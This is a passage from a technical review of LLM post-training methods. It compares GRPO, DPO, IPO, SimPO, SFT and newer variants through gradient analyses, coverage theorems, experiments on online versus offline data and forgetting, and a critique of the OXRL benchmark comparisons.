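Yan, Schwing and Wang retested HPT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with only 128 demonstrations. It averaged 38.8, slightly below the 39.8 of GRPO alone. Having so few demonstrations puts HPT at a disadvantage, because it needs one for each question the model fails. Their stronger criticism is that GRPO becomes much more competitive than earlier papers had suggested when its learning rate is raised from one millionth to five millionths. On MATH-500, their GRPO run scored 77.8, compared with 71.0 for GRPO and 81.0 for HPT in Lv and colleagues' tests. Tuning GRPO better may therefore remove much of HPT's lead on that model.

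Their FEST experiments also show how little a single step can reveal about a whole run. They ran GRPO on about 46,000 problems and used the 128 demonstrations in several ways:

| Addition to GRPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weighted SFT on the demonstrations | 39.9 |
| Training on the model's own answers to the demonstrated problems, with the decaying weight | 28.8 |
| Both | 42.4 |

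On any one step, the gradients of the two additions, SFT and training on the model's own answers, add up, but over 600 steps their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects. SFT alone gained almost nothing, and training on the model's own answers alone led to collapse, which the team attributes to repeated negative updates. Using both gave the best score.

### Preference model, regulariser and data

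Raheja and Pochhi instead divide the field along three axes: the preference model, which relates rewards to choices; the regulariser, which limits drift from the reference model; and the data distribution, which is online or offline. For offline methods they use a general loss $\Psi(z)$, where $z$ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. This loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ for DPO, $(z-1)^2$ for IPO and $\max(0, 1-z)$ for SLiC-HF.

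The slope of $\Psi$ shows how these losses behave during training. The table gives the preferred response's coefficient, leaving out the common factor $\beta$.

| Lead of the preferred response, z | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 |

All three begin by pushing in the same direction. Once the lead reaches 2, DPO still widens it slightly, SLiC-HF has stopped, and IPO is narrowing it. (This version of SLiC-HF measures the lead relative to the reference model, whereas the original compares plain log-probabilities.)

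Keeping the regulariser separate is an advantage over the gradient scheme. Raheja and Pochhi point out that PPO applies its KL penalty throughout training, while DPO's loss enforces the constraint only at the optimum. The gradient scheme obscures this difference because it folds the regulariser into the coefficient.

Their scheme is weaker as a unification. Their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, though they say that KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are also special cases of the general loss. They assign GRPO a Bradley-Terry preference model, but GRPO with a checker uses no preferences. They also list its group normalisation as a regulariser, but it doesn't keep the policy close to any other policy. The axes are not independent, contrary to their claim, because IPO's squared loss is both its preference model and the source of its extra regularisation.

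Raheja and Pochhi also say that the framework predicts failures. But in the introduction they blame mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety, on overly strong KL penalties, and in a later table they blame it on weak regularisation. A framework that supports both explanations doesn't predict much. Weak regularisation fits their theory better, since they also argue that a policy with no penalty puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer.

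### SFT as learning an implicit reward

A different route to unity runs through rewards. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT learns an implicit reward just as DPO does. They look for a reward under which the demonstrations score well compared with the best that any policy could achieve under the usual penalty:

$$\max_r\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}[r(x,y)] - \max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

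For a single prompt, DPO's derivation already gives the inner maximum as $\beta \log Z$ and the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting both, the constant cancels and leaves

$$\max_{\pi^*}\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model doesn't change during training, so its term has no gradient and the rest is ordinary SFT. The constant that cancels when DPO compares two answers also cancels here, where the demonstration is compared with the best value any policy could reach.

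The derivation relies on measuring the distance between policy and demonstrator by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Its simplification holds only for rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, but implicit rewards have no such limits. The conclusion is also rather weak, because every policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so even a model trained on random text has an implicit reward.

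In the derivation, the KL term has no effect on SFT's gradient, so Wang and colleagues proposed restraining the model with a lower learning rate instead. They tested this using length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges replies. SFT's own scores rose by only 0.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.0 for Mistral 7B. After DPO the gains were larger, from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. But Mistral's score after SimPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

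A lower learning rate could help for many reasons, so this is weak support for the theory. A more specific test used an SFT loss derived from another measure of distance, the Pearson divergence, which keeps the reference model in the gradient. This loss made the SFT models slightly worse but raised the win rates after DPO by a further 0.7 points for Llama and 1.6 for Mistral. The team also reported that its attempts to train on the SFT and DPO losses together failed. Combining them is a natural step if both learn the same kind of reward. ORPO combines imitation with comparison in one loss, so the failure may reflect how the team mixed the two rather than a basic incompatibility.

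## Whether training on the model's own fresh answers matters in itself

The shared gradient averages over answers from some source, and the claim that the methods are one algorithm treats that source as just another setting. The main rival view is that the source matters most and the exact formula for the advantage is secondary, because a model learns better from answers it has just written than from stored ones. Shao and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and online RFT gives this view some support, since the online version did better with the same coefficients.

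The view is hard to test because fresh answers usually come with a reward model or a checker, which ordinary DPO lacks.

### How much of the response space the data must cover

One reason to expect offline methods to do worse is that stored preferences contain no information about responses nobody collected. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a theorem about coverage. They assume that the data come from the reference model and look at the largest value of the ratio

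$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses. If a policy writes a response half the time and the reference model writes it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio is 500. The data then contain few examples of what the policy will write, and an error that is small on average over the data can be large on the policy's own responses.

Global coverage means that some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ limits this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit $C_{\text{loc}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Let $J$ be the usual penalised objective, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\epsilon$ the mean squared error of the implicit or learned reward on the data. Song and colleagues prove that

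$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) = O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big)$$

Online training needs only local coverage because the policy it produces can't end up very far from the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model's average score is at least $-R$ and it has no KL penalty, while no policy can average more than $R$. The best policy's penalty is therefore at most $2R$, which limits its KL divergence to $2R/\beta$.

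DPO has no such limit. Xu and colleagues had already shown this with three responses, but their example used a unanimous preference, which implies an infinite gap in reward. Song and colleagues found that DPO can fail even when rewards are finite and the implicit rewards are almost exactly right. For example, three responses might have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with $\beta = 0.1$, and DPO's implicit rewards for the first two might both be too low by 0.01. Each of those two then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its correct probability. The missing 10% goes to the third response, which the reference model never writes, so the KL divergence is infinite. The error doesn't change DPO's loss, because the gap between the first two rewards stays the same.

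The contrast is less sharp for real language models. A network gives every response some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is always finite, but a single response with a reference probability of $10^{-50}$ makes it at least $10^{50}$. The resulting guarantee is very loose, which doesn't show that DPO will fail. The local constant can also be very large. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence can be as high as 20, so a response that the policy writes half the time can be about $e^{40}$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can grow exponentially and assume that it is reasonably small.

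Shared parameters can also make up for missing data. In another of their examples, two features describe three equally likely responses: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data only compare the first two responses, and the second is always preferred. DPO lowers the weight of the first feature and raises that of the second. When the two weights have moved by −1 and +1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The second response has lost probability to the third, which was never in the data. Razin and colleagues studied this effect, called likelihood displacement. A developer would want it if the third response is the best of the three.

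Song and colleagues also tested how much of DPO's weakness comes from poor control of drift. Their method, HyPO, runs DPO on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unscored samples. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Fresh samples are evidently useful even without scores. But PPO had achieved higher win rates in similar experiments, so drift explains only part of its lead over DPO.

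### Why online and offline training should agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that offline DPO and online training should reach the same policy, then investigated why they don't. Offline DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, best fits the recorded choices. Online training searches for the reward model that best fits them, using the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs.

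Now suppose that reward models and policies are equally expressive, meaning that every reward function one can represent is also the implicit reward of some policy, and the reverse. The two searches then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

By the formula behind DPO, the best policy for this reward under the KL penalty is then

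$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) = \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)$$

So the sampling and scoring only recover the policy that DPO already found. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a policy network that can represent the solution, but it holds for any amount or coverage of data.

It doesn't contradict the coverage theorem, because the theorem treats the two kinds of reward as different sets of functions. Song and colleagues assume that a reward model's scores are bounded but DPO's implicit rewards are not. They note that if a reward model could give an unjudged response an unlimited score, online training would fail in the same way as DPO.

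Swamy and colleagues also argue from information theory that a reward model's scores for new answers contain no human judgments beyond those in the original comparisons. The reward model is computed from those comparisons, and no calculation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced it (the data processing inequality).

### The summarisation experiment

To test the prediction, they trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO in both arms. The offline arm ran DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online arm, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. It started from the same SFT checkpoint, with a single linear layer added. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both arms used the same settings and number of gradient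 steps.

GPT-4o judged the results, and the online arm's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when both arms used smaller fractions of the data. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgments.

Some assumption of the theorem must therefore fail in practice, and Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations. They object to other researchers' suggestion that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because it doesn't explain how they help. They argue that the reward model's labels add no information and that, in principle, one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. Drift can't be the whole explanation either, because both arms used the same form of regularisation.

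The extra samples may make the search easier, even if the solution is already fixed. If so, adding more should help. But when the team added prompts from the SFT dataset, nearly tripling the online training data, the win rate barely changed.

Another possibility was that reward models make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many policies. The team tested this with a narrower dataset, sampling pairs only from the SFT model and having GPT-4o choose the winners. An online round still improved the DPO policy.

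Reward models did generalise better. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than a reward built from a policy's token probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model, did worst. The three ranked in the same order at picking good summaries when there were enough samples to choose from. But all three started from the same checkpoint and used the same comparisons, so the result still needs explaining.

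### Judging may be easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging answers well takes a simpler function than writing them well. They give the example of a maze, where a reward model only has to learn that paths which reach the exit without crossing walls beat all others, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every square.

DPO doesn't avoid the harder problem by calling its policy a reward model, because a policy has to choose one token at a time. Without a reference model, the score that the best policy gives to token $a$ after text $s$ is

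$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s,a)} \exp r(y)$$

The sum runs over every response that could follow, so the policy has to account for all of them at each token, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished text.

Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. If that holds here, fitting a reward model tends to find a simple reward. Reinforcement learning would then search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training has to search all policies. The equivalence theorem doesn't account for this because it compares what the two kinds of model can represent, not what they tend to learn from limited data.

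Results on model size provide some support. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better.

They also looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. One was writing two-word summaries, which need little planning. An online round raised the DPO policy's win rate on this task by about one point at most. The other task replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. The online round gave no improvement on this task. An extra epoch of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy could still improve.

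Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out simpler ones. The reward model had no access to the reference summaries, so it could only roughly estimate ROUGE-L scores, and online training with a poor reward model should fail whichever explanation is right. Two-word summaries sampled at a low temperature may be so similar that the best and worst of 25 hardly differ.

The result with the narrower dataset is also hard for the theory to explain. An online round that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Judging summaries was still easier than writing them, yet learning a judge first brought no advantage. This time, the offline arm also trained on the SFT model's own summaries. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from whose summaries the model trained on. The information argument doesn't rule this out, because two datasets with the same information can still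 lead gradient descent to different policies.

### What a real checker adds

The information argument applies only when the reward model learned from the same data that the offline method uses. A program that runs tests or compares a result with an answer key has information that is in neither the preference data nor the policy. Its score for a new answer can reveal something that can't be calculated from the stored examples.

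The information a right-or-wrong score gives about whether an answer is correct depends on how uncertain the outcome was. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the score gives one bit. At a success rate of 5% it gives 0.29 bits on average, and at 0% or 100% it gives none. When the score gives little information, the answers in a GRPO group also tend to all get the same score.

The argument also doesn't apply to new human labels, or to a reward model that someone else trained on different comparisons. The equivalence theorem, then, gives no reason to expect offline training to do as well for most current reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It doesn't follow that every answer has to be new, since a checker can also score a large batch in advance.

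### How fresh the answers need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on its own answers and varied only how many updates passed before the generating copy of the model received the latest weights. Fully online training refreshed this copy after every update. Offline training never refreshed it, so all the answers came from the starting model. They also ran GRPO fully online, without dividing by the standard deviation or by response length.

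For mathematics, a checker scored the answers, and DPO paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. For general chat, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The table gives accuracy on the two mathematics tests and GPT-4's scores on the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
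|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

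Refreshing the answers during training raised scores by about 5 points on MATH-500 and more than 20 on each chat benchmark, but refreshing them more often made little further difference. On mathematics, answers up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones. This also makes training easier to organise, because one set of machines can generate a large batch of answers while another trains the model.

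This is the best evidence so far for the rival view. The offline arm used the same checker and loss and began with on-policy answers, so the refreshed versions must have done better because they kept their answers current. Swapping DPO for GRPO, by contrast, changed the mathematics scores by less than a point. The differences in chat were larger but less consistent. Online DPO beat GRPO by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard with this judge, but lost by 3.9 with GPT-4o as judge.

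The two experiments use the word "online" differently. Swamy and colleagues sampled answers once from the starting policy, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. Together, the experiments suggest that a model gains from training on its own answers instead of other models' answers, and gains further from generating new ones as it changes.

### Training on a fixed pool until it fails

Lanchantin and colleagues stopped at a lag of 100 updates. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, studied what happens when the lag keeps growing. In a single round, they had Qwen3-1.7B-Base answer each mathematics problem eight times, and they kept only the problems that received both right and wrong answers. They then trained the model on this fixed pool with each of four methods for 400 updates. Each update used 256 answers that the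 model had not yet trained on, so repeated examples couldn't explain any decline.

One method was plain GRPO, and another was GRPO with a capped importance weight to correct for the age of the answers. The other two, AGRO and the authors' own GGPO, are built for old data. They use a fact from DPO's derivation: under the best policy, the adjusted reward

$$R_i = r_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

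is the same for every response to a prompt. This can be tested on responses from any source. AGRO reduces the variance of $R_i$ within a group. GGPO gives each response a coefficient proportional to

$$\frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}} - \frac{1}{G}$$

When two of the eight answers in a group are right and the policy still equals the reference model, the coefficient at $\beta = 0.01$ is +0.375 for each right answer and −0.125 for each wrong one. At this point, the coefficients have the same proportions as GRPO's. As training continues, a right answer that has already gained a lot of probability gets a smaller coefficient than one that hasn't.

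The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

| Updates | GRPO | GRPO, corrected | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 80 | 37.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| 160 | 38.4 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| 240 | 38.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 59.8 |
| 320 | 39.8 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| 400 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |

Three of the methods improved by about 25 points, peaked at update 240 and then lost much of the gain. Plain GRPO never collapsed, but it barely improved. It clips each token's change relative to the policy that generated the pool. The corrected version clips relative to a recent copy of the policy being trained, which lets that policy move much further from the one that generated the pool.

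Zhang and Zhang also ran longer experiments in which the generating model received new weights at regular intervals. After 8,000 updates, these were the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Updates between refreshes | GRPO | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| 32 | 42.3 | 44.2 | 46.3 |
| 64 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 46.6 |
| 128 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 46.4 |

On MATH-500 alone, GGPO reached 71.9% when its training answers were refreshed every 128 updates, compared with a peak of 59.8% on the fixed pool. So a model can learn from fairly old answers, but it eventually stops improving if they never change.

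These runs give less support to the idea that the loss is secondary. GGPO's lead over GRPO grew from 3.9 points when answers were refreshed every 8 updates to 7.4 points when they were refreshed every 128. The choice of loss therefore matters more for a developer who reuses old answers to save on generation than for one who keeps them fresh. It is unclear how far this generalises, since the staleness experiments used a single 1.7-billion-parameter model and only mathematics.

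### RL's Razor

Training on fresh answers may matter even more for preserving a model's other abilities than for improving it at the trained task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how SFT and GRPO affect those other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In GRPO, the language models' reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no KL penalty. The SFT demonstrations for mathematics and chemistry were correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

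A training method can appear to cause less forgetting just because the model has learned less. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method could reach between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. Models trained with SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing some of their earlier ability, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the chemistry questions.

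They then looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. This took many runs, so they used a small image classifier. It first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many policies could therefore reach perfect accuracy, just as a mathematics problem can have many valid solutions. They measured forgetting by how badly the network labelled clothing after the further training.

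The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation, and SFT and GRPO runs fell on the same curve. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in its internal activations explained about 55% at most. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

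If that is right, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting only because it leaves the model closer to where it started. Suppose a model gives one correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcing both correct answers tends to preserve the ratio between them, giving 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is then $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92. Training the model on demonstrations that always use the second answer leads to the same perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect policy nearest the original one.

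This theorem concerns the divergence of the new policy from the old, whereas the best predictor in the experiments was the divergence of the old policy from the new. The direction used in the proof predicted nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation. The theorem also assumes a family of policies with a simple geometry that neural networks don't have in general.

A more convincing test gave SFT better labels. For the digits, the team could calculate which perfectly accurate labelling was closest to the original model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than GRPO. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. Sampling fresh answers is therefore one way to find a solution close to the original model, but training on a dataset that already contains such a solution also works.

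Another experiment separated fresh answers from negative coefficients. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai et al. (2025) had credited reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to its use of wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods:

| | Only correct answers | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
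| Answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods that used fresh answers behaved alike, and so did the two that used stored answers. The fresh-answer methods also stayed closer to the original model at the same accuracy. The source of the answers mattered more than the coefficients, at least for forgetting. This fits the rival view well.

### Later evidence on forgetting

The observation in *RL's Razor* has held up better than its explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is surprising on the usual theory. SFT minimises a KL divergence that penalises a model for missing anything in the data, so it might be expected to spread probability widely and keep old abilities. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which favours concentrating on a few good answers. In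 a simplified analysis with bell curves, SFT forgot less when the starting policy had a single peak, but reinforcement learning forgot less when it had several, which is probably closer to a language model.

The sharpest objection to the idea that KL divergence determines forgetting comes from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which traced the attention heads that a model relies on for its earlier tasks. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill and more of those heads than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. The result comes from a single setting, but it suggests that what a model writes doesn't fully show what has changed inside it.

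*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) offers a different explanation for a related problem, the damage done when SFT follows reinforcement learning. SFT changed the parameters far more than reinforcement learning did in every layer, so it may overwrite what the model had learned. The paper adds that the effect might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates. However, Shenfeld and colleagues had found only a weak link between the size of weight changes and forgetting. Their evidence covers hundreds of runs, but on a very small network.

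There is more agreement that how much a model forgets during SFT depends on the data. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites follow-up work in which SFT on approximately on-policy answers reduced forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, which was outside its training data. A developer who can't sample during training can therefore reduce forgetting by choosing demonstrations close to what the model would have written itself.

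## How much the choice of loss matters when the rest is held equal

If the choice of training answers can matter more than the coefficients, the loss may hardly matter. Some researchers argue that data and model size matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found early evidence that the choice between the two algorithms matters less than the choice of preference data. They ran DPO on Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT, using 14 different preference datasets. The average score over 11 benchmarks ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training, so training on a poor dataset made the model worse. When they trained with both PPO and DPO on five of the datasets, PPO scored only 0.7 points higher on average.

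Comparing 9.5 points with 0.7 somewhat overstates the importance of data, because the 9.5 depends on how bad the worst dataset is. That dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on pairs of replies, and training on it cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the range is 4.8 points. PPO's small average lead also hides larger differences that partly cancel. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.5 lower on truthfulness. On the older Chatbot Arena dataset, safety fell to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO, so the algorithm may matter more when the data are bad.

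### The OXRL experiments

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares many more methods. Li's software, OXRL, keeps the optimiser, learning rate and most other code the same, so runs differ mainly in the loss. Li ran about 240 experiments on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on GSM8K problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. SGRPO is Li's name for GRPO with a separate ratio for each token.

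| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not tested | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

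At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO performed best and SimPO was the worst of the offline methods. At 7 billion, SimPO came first and SFT barely improved on the starting model. Li concludes that the rankings depend on model size, and puts the effect of size at about 50 points, the type of training at about 10, the choice between online and offline methods at about 9, and the loss function at about 1.

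The figure for size mostly reflects differences that existed before this training, when the 7B model already differed from the 0.5B model by 56 points. Li also included eight worked examples in the prompt for the 1.5B and 7B models but none for the smallest model.

The figure for online training comes from a single model size. Li made no online runs above 1.5 billion parameters, because each needed two GPUs, and at 0.5 billion SGRPO was slightly behind both SFT and DPO. SGRPO led at 1.5 billion, but each run took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.23 for SFT.

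The comparison of SFT with DPO also does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the source of the answers differed. SFT trained the model on GSM8K's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs that the model had generated.

### Answer format and the reversal at 7B

The 3B model scores lower than the 1.5B model because of how Li marked the answers. The main results use a strict rule, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. A lenient rule takes the last number in the response. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. SFT raised the strict score by about 7 points and lowered the lenient one by about 19, so it's unclear whether training helped.

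The choice of rule also affects the ranking at 7B:

| Method | Strict | Lenient | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |

SimPO drops from first to fourth under the lenient rule. That rule can understate its accuracy, since a model that answers correctly and then keeps writing may end on another number. But even taking the higher of each method's two scores, the gap between best and worst shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.5, and SimPO leads DPO by less than a point. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about one point. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal, and on these figures it accounts for much of it.

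The 7B runs also used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the network and train small matrices added to it, whereas the main runs on smaller models updated every parameter. Li tried both methods on the 3B model and found little difference. This is weak evidence that LoRA doesn't explain the reversal, because formatting failures dominated the 3B scores and the reversal appears only at 7B, where Li did no full fine-tuning.

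Each method also has effectively only one run at 7B. A bug gave the offline methods their data in the same order whatever the random seed, so repeated runs were identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated the runs at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. The two corrected DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap twice SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B.

### MATH and general tests

The differences nearly vanish on other benchmarks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, where all five scored about 27%. On the average of three general reasoning tests, the spread was 0.47 points at that size and 0.71 at 7 billion parameters. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model was trained on.

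A simpler explanation is that training on GSM8K had almost no effect on the other tests, so the methods had little room to differ. The 1.5B model averaged 59.3% on the general tests before training, and every trained version scored between 59.0% and 59.5%. The same may be true of MATH, but Li gives no untrained score to compare against. Testing whether the loss matters on competition problems would require training the models on such problems.

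The general scores show that none of the methods did much damage to the model's other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found much more forgetting with SFT, but Li's runs were short. The batch settings imply about 150 updates each, at a low learning rate.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li's claim that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one point rests mainly on a separate experiment, which trained the 1.5B model with 20 direct losses, five times each. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%. Because one of the 19 comparisons with DPO could easily look good by luck, Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by this standard. ORPO came closest, with a gain of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.013.

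That isn't evidence that ORPO is no better. A conventional 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from about 1 to 7 points. Li says that five runs per loss were enough to detect differences of one point, but this looks far too optimistic because most of the losses varied by about two points or more between runs. With that much variation, a variant would need a true lead of roughly 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

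SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Among the online methods, SGRPO beat GSPO by 18 points and CISPO collapsed, although all three are GRPO variants that differ only in the loss. These results contradict the one-point summary. They fit a narrower claim, that a new loss can easily make results worse and hasn't yet been shown to improve them much. That is still a reasonable argument for using ordinary DPO.

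SimPO's result may have more to do with its settings than with its loss. Li set $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so a pair keeps at least half the maximum weight until the preferred response leads by $\gamma/\beta = 5$ in log-probability per token. At that point its tokens are about 148 times as likely as those of the rejected response. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, they only need to be about 1.6 times as likely. Li's version of SimPO therefore hardly distinguished between pairs the model already ranked correctly and pairs it got wrong.

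It is also unclear what the five runs measure. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value in all five runs, apparently because of the same bug. Identical models should give identical answers under Li's test procedure, yet every variant's accuracy differs between runs.

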